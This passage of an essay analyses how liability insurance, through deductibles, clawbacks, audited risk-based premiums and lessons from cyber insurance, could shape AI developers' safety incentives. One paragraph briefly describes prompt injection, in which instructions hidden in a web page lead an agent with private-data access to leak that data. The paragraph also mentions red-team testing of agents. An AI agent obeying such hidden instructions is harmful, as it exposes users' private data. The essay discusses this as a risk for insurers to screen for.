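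The developer also has to bear the retention itself. Parra and Winter's theory assumes that the customer buys only one policy. A second policy covering the deductible would remove the incentive that the deductible creates, so the first insurer should forbid it. Cover from a captive insurer is less of a problem because the loss stays within the same corporate group.

High retentions reduce the information insurers receive about accidents. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, warns that badly set cost sharing can leave companies underinsured or encourage them to delay reporting. A developer with a $2bn deductible has no financial reason to tell its insurer about a $50m accident, yet small accidents are often the best warning of a large one. The policy can make reporting small accidents a condition of cover.

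### Who inside the company pays

The discussion so far has treated the developer as a single decision-maker, but in practice shareholders bear most of a retained loss, while executives and product managers decide when to release a model. Trout lists managers' incentives among the distortions that insurers might correct.

Suppose a product chief owns 0.1% of the developer, so a $75m loss costs her $75,000. The $3m safeguard cuts the chance of that loss by four percentage points, which is worth $3,000 to her. If installing it creates a 10% risk of missing the launch date her $500,000 bonus depends on, the safeguard costs her $50,000 on average. She has a strong personal reason to release without it, even though the company's θ is high enough to justify buying it.

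A clawback that required her to return the bonus after a serious accident would make the safeguard worth another $20,000 to her, which is still not enough. Holding back three years of bonuses and canceling them all after an accident would raise this to $60,000 and change her decision. Paying the bonus regardless of the launch date would also change her decision, and it is simpler and doesn't require anyone to decide who was to blame after an accident.

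Existing clawback rules mostly address problems other than unsafe AI releases. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover incentive pay from executives when the company restates its accounts. An unsafe release would not trigger this requirement, and the rule does not cover private companies or staff below executive rank. It does forbid the company to reimburse the executive, which serves the same purpose as a ban on insuring the deductible. British regulators went further with banks, requiring them from 2015 to be able to reclaim senior bankers' bonuses for at least seven years.

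An AI developer could apply a similar rule to everyone who signs off on a release, and an insurer could offer a smaller retention in return. The period would have to be long enough for harm to appear, which may be years if the model's weights are public. Personal penalties can also tempt people to hide problems. The company could reduce this temptation by letting anyone who reported a danger before the release keep their pay, even if a more senior colleague overruled them.

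## Premiums priced on a developer's safety measures

Deductibles work even when the insurer knows nothing about a developer's safeguards, but they leave the developer with losses it may be unable to pay. An insurer that can see the safeguards can instead charge more when they are missing. In the $100m example, a developer with full cover still buys the $3m safeguard if doing so cuts its premium from $10m to $6m, in line with expected claims.

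### How accurate the price has to be

With full cover, the developer buys the safeguard only if the discount is at least $3m, which means a q of 0.75 or more. If the insurer prices less of the difference, a deductible has to supply the rest of the incentive. The smallest deductible that works, D, satisfies D + q(100 − D) = 75 in millions of dollars, so

D = (75 − 100q) / (1 − q).

| q | Discount on full cover | Smallest deductible that works |
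|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $75m |
| 0.25 | $1m | $66.7m |
| 0.5 | $2m | $50m |
| 0.7 | $2.8m | $16.7m |
| 0.75 | $3m | None needed |

At a q of 0.5 with a $50m deductible, the safeguard cuts the developer's own expected losses by $2m and its premium by $1m, which together just cover the safeguard's cost. Raising q from zero to 0.25 lowers the required deductible by only about $8m, while raising q from 0.5 to 0.75 removes the last $50m. A start-up that could not pay a $50m deductible therefore needs an insurer that prices its safeguards quite accurately.

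An insurer usually relies on an audit to find out whether a safeguard is in place. Suppose it charges $6m to a developer that passes and $10m to one that fails, and the auditor passes 95% of developers that have the safeguard and 20% of those that don't. Installing the safeguard then raises the chance of the $4m discount by 75 percentage points, which is worth $3m on average. Under this scheme, q is the difference between the two pass rates, which here is 0.75. If a lax auditor accepted written assurances and passed 70% of developers without the safeguard, q would fall to 0.25.

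### Claims, inspections and models of risk

Insurers can learn about a customer's risk from its past claims, from inspecting it, or from a causal model of how accidents happen.

Pricing on past claims, or experience rating, works like a deductible that the customer pays in installments. A $100m accident would have to raise the developer's later premiums by $75m in total, perhaps $15m a year for five years, for the developer to buy the $3m safeguard on this basis alone. The developer could avoid the increase by moving to an insurer that did not know about the accident. American car insurers prevent this by recording claims in industry databases, as Jin and Vasserman explain in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021).

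An insurer learns little from a clean record when accidents are rare. The chance of going five years without the $100m accident is 73% for a developer with the safeguard and 59% for one without it. An insurer that initially thought a developer equally likely to have the safeguard or lack it would, after five clean years, raise the probability that it had the safeguard to only 55%. The fair premium would fall from $8m to about $7.8m. By then the developer would also have replaced its models several times.

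An insurer can inspect a new model without waiting for accidents. But the inspection goes out of date when the model changes, and an inspector who finds a safeguard in place doesn't know how much it reduces the risk.

A causal model can estimate that effect by dividing an accident into steps. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to use a model for fraud, the developer's filter lets 2% through, 5% of those succeed, and each success costs a victim $50,000. Expected losses are $500,000 a year. A filter that let only 1% through would halve those losses, so the insurer could offer a discount even on a model released last week.

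The price will be wrong if the insurer's estimates are wrong. If criminals make ten times as many attempts as the insurer assumes, the discount will be a tenth of what it should be and q will be 0.1. Safeguards may also fail together. If two filters each miss one attack in 100 and the same trick defeats both, together they will still miss one in 100. An insurer that assumes they fail independently will expect them to miss one in 10,000 and set the price a hundred times too low.

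Claims records are therefore nearly useless for large, rare losses from fast-changing AI models, and insurers have to combine repeated inspection with uncertain causal models. Weil answers that insurers have never waited for loss data. They covered satellite launches before there were enough failures to estimate a failure rate, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down, because an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover. These cases show that insurers can offer cover without loss data, but not that its price would encourage safety. In the example, an insurer that charged every developer the same cautious $12m for full cover would be well protected, but q would be zero.

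### Fuel tanks in Michigan

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) tested what happens when insurers start to price risk. In 1988 the US government required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to show that they could pay to clean up leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered cleanups for a flat fee, typically $100 per tank per year, whatever the tank's age or condition. These funds were close to generous cover with a q of zero.

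The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995. Indiana carried on as before.

Private insurers based premiums on a tank's age and construction. In 2004 Zurich's annual rates ran from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. The owner of three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner. Yin and colleagues estimated that waiting the year would save about $2,700 in financing costs, so the premium savings were enough to justify replacing the tanks early.

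| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. That implies more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and, at $125,000 per cleanup, a saving of about $400m. Half of the extra fall came from sites that stayed open, where owners retired more of their old tanks. The other half came from closures, because the sites that Michigan owners closed were more prone to leak than those closed in Illinois, although they did not close a larger share of their sites. Pricing thus affected both how carefully owners ran their sites and which sites they kept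 open.

Only one state switched, so something else that happened in Michigan could explain part of the result. Michigan also began with older tanks and more leaks, which left more room for improvement. Federal rules required owners to protect old tanks against corrosion by the end of 1998, and private insurers often refused to cover tanks that did not meet this standard. Some Michigan owners may therefore have only made upgrades earlier that Illinois owners had to make later. Earlier upgrades cannot be the whole explanation, because Michigan's leak rate stayed below that of Illinois in most years up to 2003.

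Owners with private insurance might also have concealed leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and regulators required a leak check whenever an owner removed a tank. They wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

The surcharge for past leaks was a minor part of the incentive compared with the discounts for newer and better tanks. Zurich raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. For the three old tanks above, 20% is about $830 a year, so ten years of surcharges would recover only about 7% of the cost of an average cleanup.

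Insurers could ask for a tank's age and construction on a form, engineers understood how steel corrodes, and there were thousands of leaks to learn from. Insurers of frontier AI have none of these advantages yet. The study also compares cover with risk-based premiums to cover with flat premiums, so it cannot show whether an insured owner is more careful than a solvent uninsured one would be.

### Monitored drivers

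Car insurers have gone further and measured conduct directly. Jin and Vasserman studied a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speeding and hard braking, and the insurer used the results to set later premiums. Their data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

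Drivers who accepted the device became about 30% safer, measured by their claims, while it was in the car. This accounted for 64% of the difference in risk between them and drivers who refused. Most of the rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. Their scores still predicted claims after they returned the device, so the insurer had gained lasting information about each driver's risk.

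Drivers who volunteered for monitoring drove better while monitored but made more claims once it ended, according to NBER's research summary *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021). They had less incentive to drive carefully when their driving no longer affected the price. An AI developer might similarly be most careful while an insurer is testing its models, so there is reason to monitor it throughout the policy.

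Monitoring may also change how carefully people act without changing how much they do. In an earlier version of their paper, Jin and Vasserman (2019) cite another study of an American program in which drivers cut several kinds of unsafe driving but drove just as far.

Few drivers joined the monitoring program. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid being monitored, and that the program's total benefit was about $13 per driver per year. The insurer could not push drivers into the program by raising prices for those who refused, because they could buy cheap cover elsewhere.

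### Engineering ratings for nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to frontier AI, because its serious accidents are rare and potentially enormous. Seth Breitmaier of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers, told the insurance broker WTW (2026) that ANI has provided liability cover to the vast majority of the American industry for nearly seven decades. ANI's engineers inspect plants and rate their operating performance, and the rating raises or lowers the premium. ANI uses these ratings in place of a claims record, which the industry lacks.

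The premiums are small relative to the cover. According to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, owners buy $500m of private cover for each reactor site, and the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m in 2025. Even if the whole premium went to claims, it would take about 450 years to pay for one full $500m loss.

If a top rating halved the average premium, the owner would save $0.55m a year. A large reactor selling 24,000 megawatt-hours a day at $40 each earns nearly twice that in a day. The discount may still be accurate for the $500m that ANI insures, since a small risk warrants only a small premium. But it doesn't reflect harm above that amount, and it is too small to pay for a major safety upgrade.

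The inspections and the need for cover probably influence owners more than the price does, because a commercial reactor must carry financial protection to keep its license. The effect is hard to measure because every operator must have cover and almost all buy it from the same pool, so researchers have no uninsured or flat-priced American reactors for comparison.

### What AI underwriters measure in 2026

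Insurers that sell AI coverage mostly serve businesses that use AI, and the amounts they cover are small compared with a frontier developer's possible losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask customers standard questions about how they govern their AI before offering coverage. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance.

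Performance of this kind is fairly easy to price. If a tool makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 test decisions, its true error rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%, provided the test cases resemble the real ones. The insurer can repeat the test to check for model drift, where the tool gets worse as its inputs change. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Munich Re has insured against model drift since 2018.

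The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, sells insurance alongside its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. An audit against the standard examines the audited company's controls, and testers simulate failures, for instance by trying to trick an agent into revealing a customer's data. A firm that both writes the standard and sells the insurance benefits when customers think the standard is strict, but also when they find it easy to pass.

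Simulated failures give much weaker evidence about rare events than about common ones. If none of 5,000 simulated attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.06%, the usual statistical upper limit for such a result. At that rate, about 60 of 100,000 real attacks would succeed, and more could if attackers found methods the testers had not tried.

Leung and colleagues discuss agents that can read private data, take in untrusted material such as web pages, and send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make such an agent leak the data. An underwriter can check whether an agent has all three abilities without estimating any probability, and Leung and colleagues think companies should fix this weakness before insurers cover it.

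Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied mostly on insurers' public descriptions, which they warn may differ from the contracts. These descriptions are also marketing. A list of what an insurer checks does not show how much a good result lowers the premium, which q depends on.

Weil would base frontier developers' premiums on factors an insurer can observe before any loss, namely the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety evaluations, and the scope of deployment. Developers whose systems are hard to assess would pay extra, which would encourage them to give evaluators more access.

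Scope is the easiest of these to price. Weil uses workers' compensation insurance as a model, in which employers pay a premium on their estimated payroll and settle the difference at the end of the year. In the deployment model, where harm is $4m per million users, a fully insured developer would stop at the ideal 6 million users if the insurer charged $4m per million. If the insurer fixed the premium in January and ignored later growth, extra users would cost the developer nothing until renewal, and it would expand to 10 million.

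Weil proposes that certain events between renewals, such as a new frontier training run or an open-weight release (one that lets anyone download the model), should trigger the insurer to assess and price the developer again. Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy. The insurer has to set the new price before an open-weight release, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights afterwards and there will be no premium to raise if it later stops buying insurance. An insurer could require notice of the plan and quote a price that covers several years of possible harm.

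### Why premiums drift away from risk

The main obstacle is that insurers lack information. CSIS says they don't know which models their customers run, how customers govern those models, or whether the controls customers claim to have exist, a gap that cyber insurers never fully closed either. Outsiders know even less about how a frontier developer trains its models and uses them internally. Developers have reasons to withhold this information, since an insurer's report could reach competitors or become evidence in a lawsuit.

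An insurer can threaten to cancel the policy of a customer that lies, as tank insurers may when an owner conceals an earlier leak, leaving the owner to pay for the cleanup. If an AI developer lost its coverage this way and could not pay, the loss would move into the uncharged layer and fall on the developer's victims. Yearly audits by people with access to the developer's systems would give better protection, and CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to do them.

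Premium discounts for safety work that an auditor can measure may draw effort away from work the auditor cannot measure. Suppose a developer faces a possible $100m loss and has full cover above a $30m deductible. Its safety team has time for one $1m project this year. A better filter would cut the probability of the loss by four percentage points, and closer monitoring of staff access would cut it by five. With a flat premium, the filter would save the developer an expected $1.2m and the monitoring $1.5m, so it chooses the monitoring.

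If the insurer can measure filters but not monitoring, and prices filters exactly, the filter becomes worth $4m to the developer, who switches from monitoring to the filter. Expected harm is then $1m higher than without the discount. The insurer could avoid this by setting a deductible above $80m, which would make monitoring worth more than the filter again. Trout lists related failures that critics of insurance have documented, including insurers that encourage customers to avoid liability by box-checking or hiding information.

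Insurers also have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can copy. If five insurers share a market equally and a $10m project would cut claims across the industry by $30m, the insurer that paid for it would save at most $6m in claims. Insurers have sometimes solved this by funding safety work jointly. Fire insurers backed the electrical testing bureau, founded in 1894, that later became Underwriters Laboratories, and car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars.

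Making insurers share information about individual customers can discourage them from collecting it, however. Jin and Vasserman calculate that if the car insurer had to share its monitoring data, rivals could offer cheap cover to the safest drivers without paying to identify them. The insurer would then monitor fewer people, and drivers would be worse off overall. The same could happen if a government made insurers publish their audits of AI developers. CSIS's proposal for a national database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's reporting system, carries less of this risk, because incidents happen whether or not an insurer pays to find out about them.

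Competition can also push premiums below the expected cost of claims. Cutting every premium by the same amount does not weaken the incentive to buy a safeguard. If an insurer takes $2m off every policy in the $100m example, the safeguard still saves the developer $4m. Incentives weaken when insurers compete by asking fewer questions, which lowers q, or by undercharging for growth. In the deployment model, an insurer that charged $2m per million users for $4m of harm would lead the developer to sign up 2 million too many users, just as the liability shield for misuse did.

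Underpricing can go unnoticed for a long time when losses are rare. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges half the right price has a 90% chance of ten profitable years, during which it takes customers from more careful insurers. If the catastrophe then bankrupts the insurer, victims may receive much less than the policy promised.

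## What cyber insurance shows about pricing safeguards

Insurers have sold cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, data theft and ransomware, since the 1990s. They face most of the difficulties that AI insurers would, because the technology changes quickly, attackers adapt, and outsiders cannot easily check a customer's safeguards. If competition and experience were enough to raise pricing accuracy (q) for safeguards, it should have risen in this market by now.

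### Breach notices and early hopes

One of the first cyber insurance policies offered a discount for security. Steve Haase created it for online businesses in 1997, and the insurer AIG underwrote it, with premiums starting at $2,500 a year, according to the summary site getAbstract. Companies certified by the National Computer Security Association paid 25% less. At the minimum premium, the discount was $625 a year, which would not have bought much security.

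Demand for cyber insurance grew once the law made breaches expensive. In 2002 California passed SB 1386, the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal information had been stolen. Victims who learned of a theft could sue, and insurers began to cover the resulting costs. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 survey in which the average breached company spent $1.07m on lawyers, $990,000 on investigation and $170,000 on notifying people. The law made companies pay for part of the harm they had not been charged for before, and they bought insurance to transfer that cost to insurers.

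Early cyber insurance policies covered little besides data breaches. Companies could keep ransomware attacks and espionage quiet, so insurers had almost no figures on them (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market. Officials wanted growth because they thought insurers would regulate security better than the government could. They expected insurers to learn from claims which security tools worked, offer discounts to customers who used them, and update the terms every year, while a single regulation might take several years to pass.

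### Prices based on revenue and sector

Insurers' price lists from the following years show little of this. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, and three co-authors examined insurers' policies, rate schedules and security questionnaires. Their slides address whether insurers can tell one client's risk from another's (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*). Many policies used a simple flat rate, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2017) reproduced in the blog post *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. Others adjusted the price for the company's revenue or assets, its industry and the amount of cover. Only the more sophisticated ones used information about security controls.

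A premium based on revenue alone rises as the company grows but doesn't change with its safeguards, so its q for safeguards is zero. An insurer that includes controls in its formula may still give them little weight, so even the sophisticated policies may have had a low q.

Insurers mostly learned about controls from questionnaires with dozens of items. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly, or that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had missed some old accounts. As in the earlier audit example, q is the difference between the pass rates of companies with and without the safeguard. If a questionnaire passes 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones, a discount based on it has a q of only 0.15.

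Closer inspection would have raised q, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and that insurers feared losing customers to less demanding rivals. They conclude that most insurers still price by revenue and sector, so companies learn that better security will not lower their premiums.

### Ransomware and the price rises

A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, often including the cost of defending them. Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target. The table covers the American market through the ransomware surge. The loss ratios up to 2021 come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators, as listed in Peterson's *Don't Cry for the Cyber Insurance Industry* (2022). The range for 2022 and 2023 comes from the American Academy of Actuaries, and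 the last two figures come from the rating agency AM Best, as reported by Reinsurance News. The premium columns cover insurers based in the United States and use NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) and, for 2025, Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). The average premium is total premiums divided by the number of policies.

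| Year | Loss ratio | Change in total premiums | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | – | – |
| 2018 | 35.3% | – | – |
| 2019 | 44.6% | – | $680 |
| 2020 | 66.9% | +22% | $690 |
| 2021 | 66.4% | +75% | $1,290 |
| 2022 | 40–50% | +51% | $1,860 |
| 2023 | 40–50% | 0% | $1,660 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | −2% | $1,620 |
| 2025 | 53.0% | +6% | $1,600 |

Cyber insurance prices rose about a year after losses did. In the NAIC (2021) figures, the loss ratio jumped by 22 points in 2020 while the average policy cost rose by 0.38%. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, and the average premium in 2022 was 2.7 times its 2020 level. The mix of policies also changed, so the average only roughly reflects the price of the same cover.

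Trout attributes the surge to the pandemic, which sent staff home to work on poorly protected computers. On this view, insurers had priced cyber risk well but failed to foresee a pandemic. The timing only partly supports this. Claims per policy had already risen in 2018 and 2019, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projected that claims on cyber policies sold at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would reach 129% of premiums for 2019, up from 37% for 2015. Some of the 2019 policies ran into 2020, so the pandemic explains part of that figure, but even before the pandemic, ransomware was causing losses that insurers had not expected.

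Loss ratios recovered mainly because premiums rose, even as insurers paid out more. Insurers earned $3.6bn in premiums in 2021, according to NAIC (2022). At a loss ratio of 66.4%, that implies about $2.4bn in claims and defense costs, or $640 per policy. The same calculation for 2024 gives about $3.4bn, or $790 per policy.

An insurer can have a good loss ratio even if q is zero. Suppose half of its customers have expected claims of $30,000 a year and the other half, with weaker security, have expected claims of $70,000. If it charges every customer $100,000, its loss ratio will be a healthy 50%, but no customer will be able to lower its premium by improving its security. Trout thinks insurers have priced cyber risk well overall but accepts that this is little evidence of how accurately they price each customer.

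Prices have since fallen again. The first quarter of 2026 was the eighth consecutive quarter of price cuts, and the 2025 growth in premiums came mostly from one insurer, Beazley, moving existing business to the United States, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Third-party claims rose 30% in 2025. Christopher Graham of AM Best points out that insurers raised prices when losses surged during the pandemic but are now cutting prices faster as losses rise.

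Companies have used the softer market to buy higher limits and smaller deductibles. This shrinks their retained layer (R) and, if the premium ignores their security, also lowers their exposure share θ. Competition among insurers has therefore weakened the incentive created by retained losses, which is the only incentive that works when the insurer has no information about the customer.

### What the required controls achieved

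After the ransomware losses, insurers also raised deductibles and added sub-limits (lower caps on particular kinds of loss), according to NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024). Some made multi-factor authentication a condition of cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making this control standard.

A condition of cover can have a strong effect even when the premium does not vary with security. Suppose going without cover would cost a company $80,000 a year, perhaps because its customers insist on it. The company will install any required control that costs less than that. But the insurer doesn't reward it for a better control that isn't on the insurer's list, so a condition resembles the safe harbors discussed earlier, with the insurer choosing the standard.

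Some policies go further and exclude claims that result from a failure to maintain adequate security. A careless company then bears the whole loss, which gives it a strong incentive to maintain security if it can pay. If it can't, the exclusion takes insurance money away from the people the company harmed, who had no say in its security.

The evidence that these terms made companies safer comes largely from businesses that sell insurance. Claims per stand-alone policy fell by 12% in 2022, the third yearly fall in a row, according to data from Aon, a large broker (*US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends*). Aon earns commission on cyber policies and has an interest in showing that the market works, although it advised caution in applying its trends. The fall also began in 2020, before most of the tightening. The average claim on these policies grew by 66% in 2020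 and 25% in 2021, so fewer claims did not mean smaller losses.

Aon also reports that the average ransom its American clients paid fell by 77% in 2024. The NAIC attributes this to better controls and better negotiation, but a company with backups can refuse to pay regardless of what its insurer requires, and 64% of ransomware victims in a wider Verizon survey did not pay. That year, the number of cyber claims in the United States rose by almost 40% while the number of policies stayed flat.

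Selection makes all these figures harder to interpret. If insurers turn away companies without multi-factor authentication, claims per policy will fall even if no company improves its security. The number of policies dropped by about 270,000 in 2021, when insurers were tightening their terms, though higher prices would also have driven customers away. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare similar companies under different insurance terms, as Yin and colleagues did with fuel tanks. Nobody appears to have done this for cyber insurance.

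AM Best's analysts believe that better security among customers is helping to contain losses, Reinsurance News reported in July 2026. That is plausible, but they attribute the better security to growing awareness of the threat, which could have grown without insurance. Trout cites a 2021 article by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which found that new data and technology had changed insurers' behavior very little. Insurers probably sped up the spread of a few well-known controls, but there is no good evidence that they identified new ones or rewarded customers for going beyond the well-known ones.

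### Findings that lawyers kept off the record

Insurers could have learned which controls work by recording which ones each victim had in place. Schwarcz and Wolff explain why they often didn't. When a customer reports an attack, its insurer typically supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want the findings written down or shared, because people suing the company could obtain them and use them to prove carelessness.

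Suppose the victims of a breach claim $10m. They have a 60% chance of winning if a written report names the missing control, and a 30% chance if there is no report. Leaving the report unwritten therefore saves the insurer an expected $3m. Having the report might save it $1m by improving its terms for other customers, so the insurer prefers not to have one, and the next company with the same weakness doesn't learn from the breach. The lawyer has cut the company's expected liability by $3m without preventing any harm, and that $3m has moved to the uncharged layer.

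Trout calls this kind of legal maneuvering the most severe way in which regulation by insurance fails. He thinks strict liability would make it less attractive. A victim who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less use for a report about missing controls, so the company gains less by hiding it. The company could still gain by hiding evidence that its system was involved. Trout also notes that courts can hold insurers liable when they take on serious safety work for customers, which gives insurers another reason to avoid it.

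In 2022, a decade after the roundtable and two decades after California's breach law, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires some reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff, writing in 2025, expected its reporting duties to begin in 2026. They think Congress could have imposed them 20 years earlier if it had not relied on insurers to collect the data.

### Attacks that hit many customers at once

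Insurers stay solvent by spreading risk among customers who are unlikely to suffer losses together. Cyber insurers struggle to do this because companies depend on the same operating systems and cloud providers. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused about $3bn in insured losses, and the drug company Merck claimed $1.4bn under property policies. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the malware, and Merck's insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers early in 2024.

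Insurers responded by rewriting their exclusions. From March 2023, Lloyd's required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many insurers also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure and limit how much cyber cover they sell in total.

Trout infers that insurers had successfully priced in events like NotPetya, because the American cyber loss ratio was only 32.4% in the year of the attack. But the figures cannot support this. American cyber premiums were about $2bn a year around then, so a 32.4% loss ratio implies roughly $650m in claims. Most of the $3bn must have fallen on property policies like Merck's and on insurers abroad. The insurers who paid Merck had charged for property risks and probably had not priced in the attack at all.

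A fairer test is the faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which disabled computers around the world. Estimates of the insured loss run from $400m to $1.5bn, or 3% to 10% of that year's global cyber premiums of nearly $15bn. Insurers absorbed the loss without large price rises. At the upper estimate, a loss ten times the size would have exceeded a year's premiums. Insurers also depend on reinsurers, which insure insurers. Five of them write about 62% of cyber reinsurance, so cover could shrink quickly if one or two withdrew.

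A company keeps any loss its insurance excludes, so an exclusion does not directly reduce its incentive to take care. Its θ for that loss is 1 if it can pay in full, but a company with $1bn in assets that faces a $10bn excluded loss has a θ of 0.1. The exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to examine the risk.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on AI insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this history. If the law makes AI companies pay for more harm, they will buy more liability insurance, so the effect on safety will depend on insurers. Insurers will lack data, because companies rarely have to report AI incidents and a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI. They will also lack the skill to inspect complicated systems and won't know which safeguards to demand. They will therefore base premiums on a company's size and sector, help customers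 limit their liability, and exclude the largest losses from coverage. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to change how companies test and protect their systems.

They allow for exceptions, since insurers could probably price crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent, and a few already guarantee the performance of narrow AI tools. The two authors also praise California's SB 53 of 2025, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, and they consider its light penalties defensible. By their account, it limits fines to $1m even for incidents that cause more than $1bn in damage, so the fine alone would be less than 0.1% of the damage.

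Some of their evidence fits their conclusion poorly. They cite an IBM study as a sign of how hard AI is to secure. In that study, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. But access control is a basic precaution that an insurer could require without much expertise. The 97% figure doesn't prove that requiring it would help, since many companies that escaped a breach may have lacked it too.

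Cyber insurers also fell short, but the history does not show that regulators would have done better. Federal security rules for health care and finance date from 2003, yet the NAIC's 2024 report lists both sectors among those with higher claim costs. Their sensitive data and strict privacy laws may fully explain this, but the comparison gives no sign of a large gain from regulation. CSIS goes further, arguing that cyber underwriters largely determined what corporate security looked like because Congress passed so little legislation. It also says the market took about 20 years to mature.

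Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would face many of the same problems as insurers in choosing safeguards and handling catastrophes. Their strongest argument for rules is therefore that a government can require every company to report incidents, while an insurer that asks for this information may lose customers.

### Trout's reply

Trout agrees that insurers will struggle to price each AI company's risk, and that cyber insurance shows why. But he argues that a government agency will struggle too, since nearly all the expertise is in the industry. Insurers also have tools besides price, such as refusing to cover companies that do not protect their systems against malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages.

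He also finds value in crude prices, since a premium based on scale still makes a developer pay more as it expands. This helps only if the insurer estimates the average harm per user correctly, which it may not do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Trout's more important claim is that insurers put in more effort when they stand to lose more. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above roughly $100m get far more attention than smaller ones. With small policies, an insurer can enter a new market cheaply, wait for claims and adjust its prices, as cyber insurers did. An insurer that might owe billions for a single accident cannot take that approach. If the law also requires developers to buy cover, they cannot avoid inspection by going uninsured. If one insurer covers the whole industry, it has no rivals to undercut it by asking fewer questions or to copy the safety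 research it pays for.

Theory and some evidence support Trout's view, but the cyber market does not prove it. He says a few large insurers have invested in sophisticated models and loss prevention for their biggest cyber policies, though he acknowledges that Schwarcz and Wolff are more skeptical. He accepts that insurers do badly with dangers nobody has thought of, as terrorism insurers did before the attacks of September 2001, but replies that governments did not foresee those attacks either.

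### How frontier developers differ from cyber customers

Insurers could afford to inspect frontier developers much more closely than ordinary cyber customers. The average American primary cyber policy costs $2,287 a year, and cyber cover added to another business policy costs $151. After paying claims, the insurer may have about $1,000 left from the primary policy for all other expenses, which would not pay for a day of an engineer's time. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks for 6% to 10% of the policy limit. At 6%, a policy with a $300m limit would bring in $18m a year. Spending 5% of that on inspection would provide $900,000 a year for each developer.

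Insurers may also be able to measure AI use directly. Woods and Wolff (2024) include warranties and partnerships with cloud vendors in their history of cyber risk transfer. The NAIC reports that vendors offering such warranties judge the risk using detailed data from their own products, although the cover is narrow and many warranties never pay out. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has similar records of how people use it. An insurer with few customers could require access to those records as a condition of cover, though the records would show much less about the developer's internal experiments.

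Cyber insurance and AI liability insurance also differ in who suffers the harm. About 74% of American cyber claims in 2022 were for the policyholder's own losses, according to Aon figures in ProgramBusiness' *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*. A hospital that loses a week's work to ransomware has reasons to improve its security that no policy removes, such as its patients' safety. An AI developer's liability insurance pays for harm to outsiders, so weak pricing would harm its incentives more than the hospital's.

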